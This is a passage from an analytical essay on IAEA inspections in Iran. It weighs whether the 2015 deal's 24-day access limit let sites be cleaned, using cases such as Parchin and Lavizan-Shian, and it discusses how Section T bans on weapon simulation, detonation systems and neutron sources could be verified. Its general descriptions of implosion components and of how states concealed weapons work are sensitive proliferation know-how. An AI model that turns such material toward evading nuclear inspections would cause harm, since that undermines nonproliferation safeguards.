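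The IAEA had good reasons in 2020 to keep its request under the older rules separate from the deal. Iran was using the deal as grounds for refusing to discuss the past, and a request under the older rules undercut that argument. Section Q would also have sent the dispute to the Joint Commission, where the Western members no longer had the five votes they needed. If the IAEA had made its request under Section Q on 26 January, the deadline would have been 19 February, six months before inspectors entered Varamin. With five votes, the procedure might have saved most of that time or produced an open breach in February.

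The table compares the delays with the 24-day deadline. Each delay runs from the request for access, except at Turquzabad, where it runs from the IAEA's first question in January 2019 because the agency's reports do not give the date of the access request.

| Site | Work or storage ended | Samples taken | Days from request to samples | Multiple of 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | 2002 | August 2003 | About 170 | 7 |
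| Dair Alzour | Bombed September 2007 | June 2008 | 52 | 2 |
| Turquzabad | 2018 | February 2019 | Under 60 | Up to 2.5 |
| Varamin | 2003 | August 2020 | About 215 | 9 |
| Marivan | 2003 | September 2020 | About 245 | 10 |
| Site linked to Dair Alzour | Unknown | 2024 | Over 5,700 | Over 230 |

Inspectors waited at least twice the 24-day deadline at every site except perhaps Turquzabad, and they still found uranium at all of them. The cleaning took less time than the total wait, though. Inspectors saw the whole workshop at Kalaye in May and found it changed in August, so Iran may have refitted it in under three months. Syria cleared and levelled much of Dair Alzour within 48 days. No case shows what a government can achieve in 24 days, but cleaning the same building should be harder in less time.

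Albright argued in 2015 that a government expecting inspectors would design a different building, one meant to be emptied. The evidence from these sites doesn't refute his argument. Iran and Syria cleaned them after the work had stopped or an attack had exposed it, and nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that anyone had planned them for a quick clean-up.

### Clean sites that do not appear in the record

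For every site in the table, someone outside the IAEA drew attention to the place or to the work done there, inspectors eventually took samples, and laboratories found uranium. The table therefore leaves out any site that a government cleaned perfectly and nobody ever suspected. It also leaves out any site where inspectors took samples and found nothing, because they could not tell a perfect clean-up from a false tip.

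Researchers cannot work out how often clean-ups fail, because they can count the failures but do not know how many clean-ups succeeded. In October 2003, after press and other public reports of enrichment at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran, Iran let inspectors into three locations there. They saw no sign of enrichment work and took samples. Clean samples from such a site could mean either that no enrichment took place or that the traces were successfully removed.

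Even if the five main sites were a fair sample, they would not prove that detection is close to certain. If inspectors had only a 55% chance of finding uranium at each cleaned site, they would still find it at all five about one time in 20. The sites are also not fully independent, because some of the uranium at Turquzabad probably arrived in containers from Varamin.

A few such sites are enough to refute the critics' broadest claim, that a state can count on cleaning up if it has weeks or months. But no number of them can prove the defenders' broadest claim, that traces always survive, because any site cleaned successfully would be missing from the list.

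The IAEA's reports on the investigation it began in 2019 cover four undeclared locations in Iran. Inspectors sampled Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan and found uranium at all three. They did not sample the fourth, Lavizan-Shian, because Iran had razed and levelled it so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the agency saw no value in going back.

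## Cleaned sites where the evidence was lost or disputed

Inspectors had taken samples at Lavizan-Shian once before, in June 2004, and laboratories found no nuclear material in them. The IAEA now believes that Iran had drilled uranium metal there in 2003. Laboratories found two uranium particles in samples from Parchin, a military base that inspectors had spent years trying to enter, and officials drew different conclusions from them. These two sites support critics of the 24-day deadline better than the sites where laboratories clearly found uranium.

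### Lavizan-Shian

Lavizan-Shian was a defence ministry site in Tehran. Iran told the IAEA that a Physics Research Centre had opened there in 1989 to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents. Iran listed eleven of the centre's activities but, citing security, would not list its equipment. Satellite photographs show that Iran razed the whole site between August 2003 and May 2004, according to Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*, and American officials accused Iran of also removing the topsoil.

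The matter came up at the Board of Governors in June 2004. The IAEA asked for access on 22 June, and inspectors were on the site by 28 June (IAEA, 2004). Six days is a quarter of what the 2015 deal would later allow, but the buildings had gone before the agency asked to see them, and a limit on how long a state can refuse access doesn't help when the clean-up is finished before the request.

Iran said it had razed the site to return the land to the city after a dispute between the municipality and the ministry, and it provided supporting documents. By 2012 the site was a park.

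Inspectors sampled soil and plants from the razed site, two whole-body counters (machines that measure radioactivity inside a person), and a trailer that had reportedly housed one of the counters. Iran had not made a second trailer available by that November. The soil and plant samples showed no evidence of nuclear material, but the IAEA (2004) warned that any such material would be very difficult to detect after the razing, and that without the buildings it could not verify what Iran had done there.

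The agency did take samples, so Albright and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the clean-up made sampling impossible. They also report that Iran refused to let inspectors see the rubble it had hauled away. This mattered because floors and walls would have been much better places to look than bare soil.

In January 2006, after Iran had razed the buildings at Lavizan-Shian, inspectors sampled vacuum equipment that they believed had come from the laboratory there. The Mail & Guardian reported that it carried traces of highly enriched uranium. The same article said that Iran destroyed the site after the IAEA asked to investigate it, but by the agency's dates, the request came after the demolition. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons, gives the enrichment levels as 36% and 54%. Iran blamed the foreign supplier for the contamination, which is plausible because Iran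 had imported contaminated parts for its centrifuges. The particles don't show that anybody enriched uranium at Lavizan-Shian.

In January 2022 the IAEA gave Iran a different account of the site. It had concluded that Iranians there drilled a disc of natural uranium metal and chemically processed the flakes, at least twice. In its May 2025 report, the agency said this work was done in 2003 to make "explosively-driven neutron sources", according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Such a source gives off a burst of neutrons when explosives crush it, and in a bomb those neutrons start the chain reaction. Albright and colleagues report that the agency also concluded that Iran built some of the sources into scaled-down implosion systems and tested them. The metal came from about 10 kg that Iran had made in a Tehran laboratory and never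 declared.

No sample from the site supports this finding. The IAEA worked from other information, and it holds a complete copy of the archive of Iranian weapons documents that Israel made public in 2018. Iran calls the evidence baseless and says it comes from an enemy. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran also claims that the agency declared the Lavizan-Shian issue closed in 2004. But in the report Iran cites, the agency wrote that it was still assessing information about the site and was waiting for more.

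If the IAEA is right that Iranians drilled uranium at Lavizan-Shian, the site is the critics' best case. Swipe samples from the drilling rooms would have had a fair chance of picking up uranium, but Iran prevented this by removing the rooms. The work took months and was visible to satellites, and the empty ground made other governments more suspicious. A state could not do the same thing discreetly in 24 days, though the clearing at Dair Alzour suggests that it could do much of the work in seven weeks.

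### Which clean-up "left no traces"?

Heinonen (2015), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing*, told the House task force that some of Iran's concealment in 2003 "left no traces to be detected through environmental sampling". This became one of the most quoted lines of the 2015 debate, but he named no site. His previous sentence is about work "without nuclear material present". If he was still talking about that work, the claim is true but trivial, because swipes would find no uranium there even if nobody had cleaned the site.

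His remarks to reporters that month were more specific. He gave The New York Times the example of Kalaye Electric, where only the unrenovated rooms had shown uranium. The Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader* describes two cases from 2003, Kalaye and a laser enrichment plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, but does not mention samples from Lashkar Ab'ad. Its account of Kalaye matches the one in the Times, except that it gives the delay there as two weeks. The IAEA's record shows a delay of more than five months.

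Heinonen most probably meant the renovated rooms at Kalaye. Lavizan-Shian fits his words better, but neither article reports him naming it, and in 2015 the IAEA had not yet concluded that anyone had used uranium there.

The journalist Gareth Porter replied in Truthout's *Ex-IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal* that Kalaye was "the one documented case" of such a clean-up and that the IAEA had found uranium there anyway. That rebuts the claim, made by some campaigners against the deal, that Kalaye as a whole came up clean. It doesn't answer Heinonen's statement to the Times that the thorough part of the job had worked. Porter's point matters more at a large workshop, where inspectors can swab every room and need only one that the cleaners neglected. The small bomb-parts workshop that worried Heinonen might have no neglected room. Kalaye is little help in judging such a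 place, because Iran left parts of Kalaye uncleaned.

Porter weakened his article by attributing to Heinonen a remark that the Times had quoted from Albright, that Iran might be able to clear out a small site in 24 days. He also quoted Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, who argued that by the time a state is making weapon components "only a handful of days are left", so inspectors would be too late anyway. Kemp's argument is a reason to think the 24 days are irrelevant to the last stage of a bomb programme, but it doesn't show that they are too few to clean a site. It also assumes that a state leaves all its work on uranium parts until the end, whereas the IAEA thinks Iran was machining natural uranium for neutron sources in 2003, long before it had any weapons-grade material.

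### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA was asking to visit it by October 2004, and Iran let inspectors in twice in 2005. The inspectors later came to believe they had gone to the wrong building. Other governments afterwards gave the agency information, including satellite pictures, indicating that Iran had installed a big steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder was supposedly a chamber for setting off up to 70 kg of high explosive, enough to test how evenly a mock bomb core is squeezed.

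In February 2012 the agency asked to see that building. Inspectors did not get their samples until September 2015, about 1,300 days later, or more than 50 times the deal's 24-day limit. Meanwhile, they watched the site by satellite. Iran shrouded the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of it. Iran also demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes these events.

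The compromise that ended the refusal dates from July 2015, when Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "road map" for settling old questions about weapons work. The road map was separate from the nuclear deal and did not involve the 24-day procedure. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them with video and still cameras and GPS. This let Iran say at home that no foreign inspectors had collected material on its bases, according to The New York Times' *Atomic Agency Defends How Iran Collected Evidence at Secret Base* (2015). Members of Congress compared the arrangement to letting athletes supply their own samples for drug tests.

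Amano answered that the agency had kept responsibility for the process and could vouch for the samples. Rauf approved of sampling by Iranian staff on the assumption that inspectors had "direct supervision and control", and it is questionable whether supervision by camera meets that condition. GPS and video can show that a swipe came from the right wall, but they are worse at showing how hard the technician pressed, or whether an inspector in the room would have noticed a dusty corner and asked for a swipe there instead. I think the comparison with athletes was unfair about tampering, which would have been hard to do on camera, but reasonable about thoroughness.

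Amano and his deputy visited the building on 20 September, after the sampling. They saw no chamber, but saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked unfinished.

Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no such chemicals, and new satellite pictures supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that its information did not support Iran's account. The absence of these chemicals is weaker evidence against that account than the pictures are, because a refit that removed uranium might have removed explosive residue too.

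The agency concluded that the clean-up had "seriously undermined" effective verification, as Amano had feared. But a footnote to the assessment reports that the laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, which gives some support to Vogt's claim that cleaning never gets rid of uranium.

### Why two particles settled nothing

The IAEA wrote that two particles were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material". One reason for caution is that so few particles could have arrived by accident, for example on someone's sleeve. Their isotopes were those of ordinary natural uranium, so they showed no sign of enrichment or of a reactor. Such a result is also hard to confirm, because the agency requires separate laboratories to agree and two particles can appear in at most two sets of swipes.

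Solomon (2016), in *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work*, reported that the Obama administration went further and thought the particles were probably tied to Iran's old weapons programme. A senior official told him that the particles fitted what the United States already understood about Parchin, but "by themselves don't definitively prove anything". Einhorn, the former negotiator, also called the evidence technically inconclusive, and said the administration believed it had other information.

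Both positions can be sensible, because people who start with different beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same samples. To take an invented figure, suppose that two such particles are five times as likely to turn up where someone has tested explosives with uranium as where nobody has. Someone who had put the chance of such tests at 10% should then raise it to about 36%, while someone who had seen secret intelligence and started at 90% should raise it to about 98%. The IAEA also had to justify its conclusion to a Board that included countries friendly to Iran, which a government briefing a newspaper did not have to do.

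Officials considered two innocent explanations plausible but unlikely: someone had brought the uranium in during the sampling, or it came from depleted-uranium weapons. The IAEA described the particles as natural uranium, not depleted, which counts against the second explanation. Albright and colleagues have since written that Iran tested some of the neutron sources from Lavizan-Shian in the chamber at Parchin. If so, one would expect to find natural uranium there.

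In FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), Heinonen wrote that re-sampling was the IAEA's standard next step after an inconclusive result, but that he saw no sign in the agency's reports that it had asked for more samples. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's group, later found no sign in the reports of a second visit. Iran had said that the first visit would not be repeated. A senior American official told Solomon that the United States already knew what Iran had done at Parchin and that going back would probably reveal little. That may have been true for Washington, but a second visit would have served to inform everyone who had not seen the intelligence.

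Senator Tom Cotton, an opponent of the deal, complained that traces had survived at Parchin although Iran had been "literally replacing layers of soil" there, according to his office. He meant this as proof of bad faith, but it is also strong evidence that environmental sampling works, which helps the case of the deal's supporters. There was no further round of sampling at Parchin, and Iran faced no penalty for what it did to the building between 2012 and 2015.

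### Detecting, explaining and punishing

Iran's record shows three separate results: laboratories detect nuclear material, the IAEA establishes what somebody did with it, and other governments impose a consequence. Much of the 2015 argument treated these as a single event, "getting caught", but any one of them can happen without the next. At Lavizan-Shian, the IAEA established what had been done even though laboratories had not detected nuclear material.

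| Site | Detected | Explained | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Uranium, 2003 | Iran admitted testing centrifuges | Part of breach finding, 2005 |
| Lavizan-Shian | Nothing in soil, 2004 | IAEA: uranium metal for neutron sources (Iran denies it) | Set aside 2022; part of breach finding, 2025 |
| Parchin | Two particles, 2015 | IAEA rejected Iran's account; no finding on uranium use | File closed, 2015 |
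| Turquzabad | Uranium, 2019 | IAEA: a store (Iran denies it); contents now missing | Part of breach finding, 2025 |
| Varamin | Uranium, 2020 | IAEA: uranium conversion (Iran denies it) | Part of breach finding, 2025 |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium, 2020 | IAEA: explosive tests; Iran's account of the particles possible | Set aside 2023 |

Parchin shows that the consequences of an inspection can depend little on the evidence. In July 2015 the governments negotiating with Iran had already agreed to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue" of past weapons work. The IAEA's assessment that December mentioned the two particles in a footnote. It concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. The Board closed the file on 15 December, and the main sanctions were lifted in January.

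Iran has relied on that closure ever since to argue that the IAEA had no right to reopen these matters. Heinonen gave the best reply in 2016, before the dispute began. He argued that the Board had finished with one agenda item, but the safeguards agreement still required the agency to check, with no end date, that Iran had declared all its nuclear material. The uranium at Turquzabad was also new information.

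In the investigation that began in 2019, laboratories found uranium in samples from three sites within two years, but by 2025 the IAEA still had not fully explained it. In its reply that year, Iran mentioned particles at Turquzabad enriched to as much as 18%, said it did not know where they came from, and suggested sabotage. The agency could not say whether the material from the undeclared sites had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or hidden. It had meanwhile stopped pursuing two of the four cases. For Lavizan-Shian, it cited Iran's silence, the levelling of the site and the passage of time. It used the phrase "no longer outstanding", and Albright and colleagues stress that the agency does not mean "resolved" by this. The difference cannot have mattered much to Iran, because after it razed the site and waited, the questions about it stopped for three years.

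The consequence for Iran took longest to arrive. The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024. In November 2022 it declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran act, wording that under the safeguards agreement lets the Board demand action without delay, even while a dispute is still going through other procedures. Iran's next notable step was to bar several experienced inspectors in September 2023, which the agreement formally allows. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, two years and seven months after the "essential and urgent" declaration.

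The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material and activities. It noted the agency's conclusion that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but did not base the breach on that programme. It listed the sanitizing of sites among the obstructions it regretted. This is some comfort for the deal's defenders, because a state can face a penalty for cleaning up and stonewalling even when nobody can prove what it cleaned up. But the Board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council.

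### Access since the strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States later joined. Before the attacks, the argument over inspections was about places the IAEA did not know of or could not enter. Since then, Iran has kept inspectors out of enrichment plants that it had declared and that they had been visiting for years.

Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, by the IAEA's estimate. Enriched further, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs. Iran refused to say what had become of it, according to *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, a Reuters account of the agency's February 2026 report carried by The Express Tribune. The IAEA called inspections "indispensable and urgent". Swipe samples are not much use here, because Iran is already known to have enriched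 uranium at these plants and particles could not show where the stock had gone. Inspectors need to find the containers and weigh them, and a delay helps a government move containers far more than it helps one clean a site.

In 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. On 20 November, the IAEA Board passed a resolution urging Iran to apply safeguards in full and account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the agreement in response (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The 24-day procedure was no longer available either, because Iran had declared the JCPOA terminated that October. The war that began in February 2026 and the memorandum of that June have not ended the argument over access, and Western governments continue to press Iran at the IAEA to let inspectors back in.

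The remaining requirements for access use older language that sets no number of days. When the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, it told Iran to give inspectors access "without delay". If Britain, France and Germany are right that UN sanctions are back in force, so is Resolution 1929 of 2010, in which the Security Council also required access "without delay" to any site, equipment, person or document the agency asked for. The Board evidently agrees with them, since it has asked for reports on Iran's compliance with the Council's resolutions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is one of those reports. "Without delay" is stricter than 24 days on paper, but neither text sets a day on which a slow answer becomes a refusal, or provides for a vote to settle the matter by a certain date. The Security Council's demand was already in force when Iran kept inspectors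 out of Parchin for three and a half years.

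## Weapons work that uses no nuclear material

The disputes over cleaned sites in Iran and Syria were mostly about uranium particles. Some of the work needed to build a bomb involves no uranium or plutonium, so it leaves no nuclear particles for swipe samples to pick up, however quickly inspectors arrive. This is the critics' strongest argument, and the 2015 deal lists activities that can be used to test it.

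Section T of Annex I consists of a single paragraph, number 82. In the text that the UN Security Council attached to its resolution, Iran promises not to design, develop, acquire or use:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices (82.1);
- multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for such a device (82.2);
- explosive diagnostic systems suitable for developing one, meaning streak cameras, framing cameras and flash X-ray cameras (82.3);
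- explosively driven neutron sources, or specialized materials for them (82.4).

Under Section T of the deal, the Joint Commission could approve detonation systems and diagnostic equipment for non-nuclear purposes, "subject to monitoring", but it could not approve simulations or neutron sources. In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Albright and Heinonen (2017) credit the section with closing a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not name these activities. Section T has no expiry date.

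All four activities concern implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a bomb's core until it can sustain a chain reaction. The squeeze must be very even and precisely timed, as Bergner and Laderman (2026) explain in *High-Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes*. A multi-point system sets off the explosive in many places at once so that the shock moves inward, and diagnostic equipment shows whether it did. The neutron source starts the chain reaction. Computer models predict how the parts will behave together.

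### Explosives and cameras

High explosives leave residue, but it proves little because mines, quarries, oil companies, demolition firms and every army use such explosives. Bergner and Laderman note that even TATB, a very stable explosive found in some nuclear weapons, has a civilian use in deep oil wells. The shape of a charge would be better evidence, because a hemisphere set off at many points is hard to explain as ordinary ammunition. But Iran could truck such a charge away or detonate it.

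In 2015, Iran told the IAEA that it had a conventional military need for multi-point technology, dating back to the mid-1990s. It said it had worked with flat and cylindrical arrangements but never spherical ones. The agency judged that the technology had features relevant to a nuclear device and "a small number of alternative applications". Oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point systems, according to *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017).

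The shock crosses the charge in microseconds, so engineers need special equipment to record it. A streak camera records how the light along a single line changes over time, a framing camera takes a very rapid series of pictures, and flash X-rays show the metal inside the explosion. None of this equipment leaves a residue, and most of it would fit in a van, though the largest X-ray machines need their own building.

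Purchases are more revealing. Albright and Heinonen cite two Russian-made high-speed cameras that Iran bought through a German broker, as well as enquiries to suppliers in Britain and Germany in 2001. Iran confirmed to the IAEA that it had asked about one high-speed camera, but said the enquiry was for a conventional purpose and that it never bought the camera.

Owning such equipment is still weak evidence of nuclear work. Porter reported in Truthout that the IAEA justified a 2004 request to visit Parchin by pointing to buildings that resembled one at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory. The Aldermaston building housed high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment. He objected that armies everywhere test conventional weapons with the same equipment, which is presumably why Section T lets the Joint Commission approve its use.

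Engineers can also put off using uranium by practising with substitutes. IAEA (2011) reported information from governments that Iran had made simulated bomb parts from dense materials such as tungsten. Iranians had reportedly also practised a process for making uranium metal with lead oxide, to avoid contaminating the workplace. If the IAEA's information is right, Iran already knew how to postpone using uranium, which defenders of the deal were counting on to reveal explosive tests.

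### Neutron sources, centrifuge parts and uranium metal

Work on neutron sources is the most likely of the four banned activities to leave a nuclear trace. *Neutron Source*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes an Iranian design in which natural uranium holds deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Iran carried out two explosive tests of such sources, on 15 February and 3 July 2003, according to the Jerusalem Post, which cites Albright's account of the IAEA's May 2025 report. Each test would have scattered uranium, but the IAEA had heard that Iran cleaned the test location afterwards. According to one government, Iran spent four years from about 2006 checking the design, partly with non-nuclear material to avoid contamination. Iran denies working on such sources, and the IAEA came to regard one of its indicators as weaker than it had thought.

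Centrifuge parts, which Section T does not cover, raise the same problem because they carry no uranium until the centrifuge runs. Heinonen told Congress in October 2017 that Iran had made most of its key centrifuge parts, including rotors, in workshops owned by the military (*Statement by Olli Heinonen at the House Foreign Affairs' Hearing*). He thought the machine tools were very likely still there. Iran's military industries also use these tools, and the same special steel and carbon fibre, for other work, so Iran would need to remove only the finished parts and the drawings before an inspection.

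Machining uranium metal is very different, because it spreads particles and Iran could not be sure of having removed them all in 24 days.

| Activity | Equipment | Evidence at the site | Do 24 days matter? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | A computer and some files | Usually none once the files are gone | No, minutes are enough | Documents, defectors, published papers |
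| Multi-point detonation | Shaped charges, a firing range, perhaps a steel chamber | Ordinary explosive residue | Only for a chamber or building | Documents, foreign experts, satellite pictures |
| Explosive diagnostics | Cameras, X-ray machines | None | Rarely, a day is enough for most of it | Purchase records |
| Neutron sources | Small capsules, neutron detectors | Uranium, unless engineers used a substitute | Yes, if they used uranium | Documents, purchase records |
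| Centrifuge parts | Large machine tools | Metal and carbon-fibre waste | Little, because the machines have other uses | Import records, supplier accounts |
| Machining uranium metal | Furnace, lathe, ventilation | Uranium particles | Yes | Missing uranium, documents |

### Computer simulation

Simulating an implosion takes two kinds of calculation. A hydrodynamic code divides the explosive and the metal into small cells and calculates, in very short time steps, how pressure moves each one. It uses an "equation of state", a formula that relates a material's pressure to its density and temperature. A neutronic code then simulates a large number of neutrons moving through the compressed core. For each neutron, the code randomly selects, using measured probabilities, whether it escapes, is absorbed or splits an atom. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last, the reaction grows,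 and the growth rate helps predict the size of the explosion.

Engineers also use hydrodynamic codes to design armour-piercing shells and neutronic codes to design reactors. Whether a calculation breaches 82.1 depends on what it describes, and a single input file can determine that.

Weapons design calculations do not require a large computer. American bomb designers in 1945 did part of their arithmetic on punched-card machines. So there may be no special building for a satellite to photograph and no unusual purchase to trace.

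At a 2015 hearing, Heinonen called simulation and multi-point systems "extremely difficult to verify" because they are non-nuclear and lack an "easy signature to spot". Sherman's *Former IAEA Official* reported this as meaning that the deal had no way to verify such work, a stronger claim than Heinonen made. At the same hearing, Heinonen rated the deal's ability to verify undeclared sites five out of ten.

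Someone can delete a simulation in minutes and destroy the disk in an hour. An inspector might recover something from a backup or a log, but only after finding the right machine and getting permission to search it. When Iran discussed its modelling of explosives with the IAEA in 2015, it refused to give details because the work had military uses, an objection it could also raise to a search of almost any computer on an army base.

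For this kind of work, it makes no difference whether the limit is 24 days or the Additional Protocol's 24 hours. Even the unannounced inspections that Schumer demanded would probably find nothing unless someone had told the inspectors which computer to search. So the critics' best example of work that Iran could hide is a poor argument for a shorter deadline.

The IAEA nevertheless learned of Iranian simulations. In 2011 it reported that two governments had given it information about studies from 2008 and 2009, including the models and results. The studies calculated how a sphere of highly enriched uranium would behave under shock compression and how large the explosion would be. The agency could not see what use the studies had apart from a nuclear explosive. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but it called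 the calculations "incomplete and fragmented".

Iran said it had never done such studies. It showed the agency a doctoral thesis to explain some published work on neutrons. The agency noticed that Iranian publications shared some wording and dimensions with the studies described by foreign governments. That overlap is useful evidence, but inspectors could not have found it by searching a building.

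The most detailed public accusation since then also relies on published papers. For *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (2024), Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright surveyed several hundred recent Iranian papers and examined 157 closely. Many used MCNP, a neutron code written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and widely used in universities. One 2018 paper improved a method for calculating how fast a neutron population grows, which matters in weapon design. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright argue that Iran has spread weapons research across its universities under academic cover and is probably violating 82.1.

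The survey shows that Iran has people who could do this work, but it is much weaker evidence that they have done it. Gorwitz and colleagues picked the 157 papers for their relevance to weapons, and reactor physicists in many countries publish similar calculations. Paragraph 82.1 bans models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, but not every code that could be used to simulate one. Gorwitz and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that nobody publishes a secret weapon design. They treat the papers as the published part of other work, and as a way of training scientists whom a weapons programme could later recruit.

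A more direct sign came around March 2024, when American and Israeli intelligence agencies learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling and metallurgical research that could be useful for a bomb, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The purpose of the modelling was unclear. Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024) had reported a month earlier that some officials in both countries found it worrying, while others called it a "blip". The United States warned Iran privately, and an American official said the message had worked.

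In a one-page assessment that July, American intelligence told Congress that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device" (quoted in Lipin 2024, *Researchers*). Before the strikes of June 2025, the American and Israeli governments still drew different conclusions from shared intelligence. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts wanted more conclusive signs, while the Israelis favoured early warning and pre-emptive action.

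### How the earlier work came to light

Most of what outsiders know about Iran's nuclear weapons work that used no nuclear material comes from documents and interviews. In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of more than a thousand pages, with engineering drawings, videos and everyday correspondence. More than ten governments gave it records of purchases, foreign travel and payments. Agency staff also interviewed a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran and met a foreign explosives expert who had worked there from about 1996 to 2002, supposedly on making tiny diamonds.

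According to governments that informed the IAEA, senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to the work in late 2003, and staff then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of what they had been doing. But they first recorded what each project had achieved. A state that wants to use its research later has to keep the results somewhere, and others may find them, as Israel did when it seized a large part of Iran's archive in January 2018. This weakens the critics' argument about simulation, because a state that deletes every copy of a calculation can no longer use it.

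But the IAEA tends to get documents late. It received the collection about two years after the halt, and the archive 14 years after. The agency also said it understood Iran's activities after 2003 less well because it had less information about them.

### Does weapons work matter without bomb material?

Defenders of the deal replied that a weapon design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whose production inspectors were monitoring. This reply is weaker if a state can make the material faster than it can design the weapon. A state can do both at the same time, so the wait for a bomb is roughly as long as the slower of the two. If each takes a year, finishing the design secretly beforehand does not shorten the wait, but if the material takes only three weeks, a finished design cuts the wait from a year to about three weeks.

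The reply was therefore fairly strong in 2015, when the deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. It weakened once Iran stopped observing the limits. By May 2024 Iran had about 142 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and Axios reported that it would need several weeks to enrich this to weapons grade. The reply would have weakened even if everyone had kept to the deal, because the enrichment limits were due to expire and Section T had no expiry date.

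Scott Kemp's argument that inspectors would arrive too late applies to making the bomb's uranium parts. A state can turn those parts into a bomb in a few days only if it has already finished the explosives, the neutron source and the design. So his argument is a reason to look for that earlier work, which Section T covers. The Iranian archive suggests that this work can take years. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the neutron source project began in spring 2000 and was due to finish in November 2003, and that the programme expected to have five weapons by March 2004.

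Another reply is that foreign governments would see the clean-up, as they did at Parchin. They would probably notice the removal of any large test chamber, but satellites would not show a scientist erasing a disk, and a van carrying two cameras out of an army base would attract no attention.

Critics, most clearly the Bipartisan Policy Center, replied that weapon design was the skill Iran most lacked. Later evidence suggests that Iran had learned more than the centre assumed. The Times of Israel's *Think tank* describes four tests at Marivan of full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, without the weapons-grade uranium or the neutron source. It cites the institute's reading of the IAEA's 2025 report. Iran denies having sought a bomb.

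If this account is right, Iran had less to gain from new secret tests than critics feared. But Gorwitz and colleagues point out that data from the old tests can help scientists check new simulations, which reduce the number of physical tests they need. A programme could therefore replace some tests that satellites might notice with simulations that they could not.

### The dispute over verifying Section T

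The deal banned these activities without saying how anyone would check. In the paragraph before Section T, Iran promises to give the IAEA access to verify its work on separating uranium isotopes. Section T contains no such promise, and it uses the phrase "subject to monitoring" without specifying who would do the monitoring.

For more than a year after the deal took effect in January 2016, the IAEA's quarterly reports did not mention Section T. In June 2017 the agency added one sentence saying that its verification of several sections, including T, "continues". Heinonen complained that nobody could tell from this whether inspectors had visited anything or had only read Iranian journals.

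He and Albright proposed that August that the IAEA treat Section T like a declared enrichment plant, with routine visits that would not amount to an accusation. Iran would declare its relevant equipment and sites, and inspectors would check them. They found no public sign that Iran had asked the Joint Commission to approve its cameras or its multi-point detonation work, so they thought Iran might already be in breach.

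On 26 September, Amano told Reuters, "Our tools are limited." He said that Iran had agreed to declarations, safeguards or access elsewhere in the deal, but that he saw no such commitment in Section T (*IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, VietNamNet, 2017). Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate there. Two days after the interview, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, responded that the parties needed "a common understanding" of the deal's terms (*Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, Iran Watch, 2017).

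Blanc had a stronger legal argument than Russia. The Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify Iran's "nuclear-related commitments", and Section Q is broad enough to cover them. He reported that the agency thought it could do 90 to 95% of its Section T work under the Additional Protocol alone. That figure describes the agency's legal authority, not its chance of finding anything, because inspectors may have the right to enter a university computer centre without knowing that they should.

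He also opposed the proposed fixes. He thought that Iran would probably submit an incomplete declaration, and that a detailed list of forbidden equipment might let Iran work just below the thresholds. The risk with thresholds is real, but I think he undervalued the declaration. Even an incomplete one can be useful, because an undeclared camera that turned up later would be a breach whatever Iran had used it for. That November, Amano still wanted a declaration, according to Manson (2017) in *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*.

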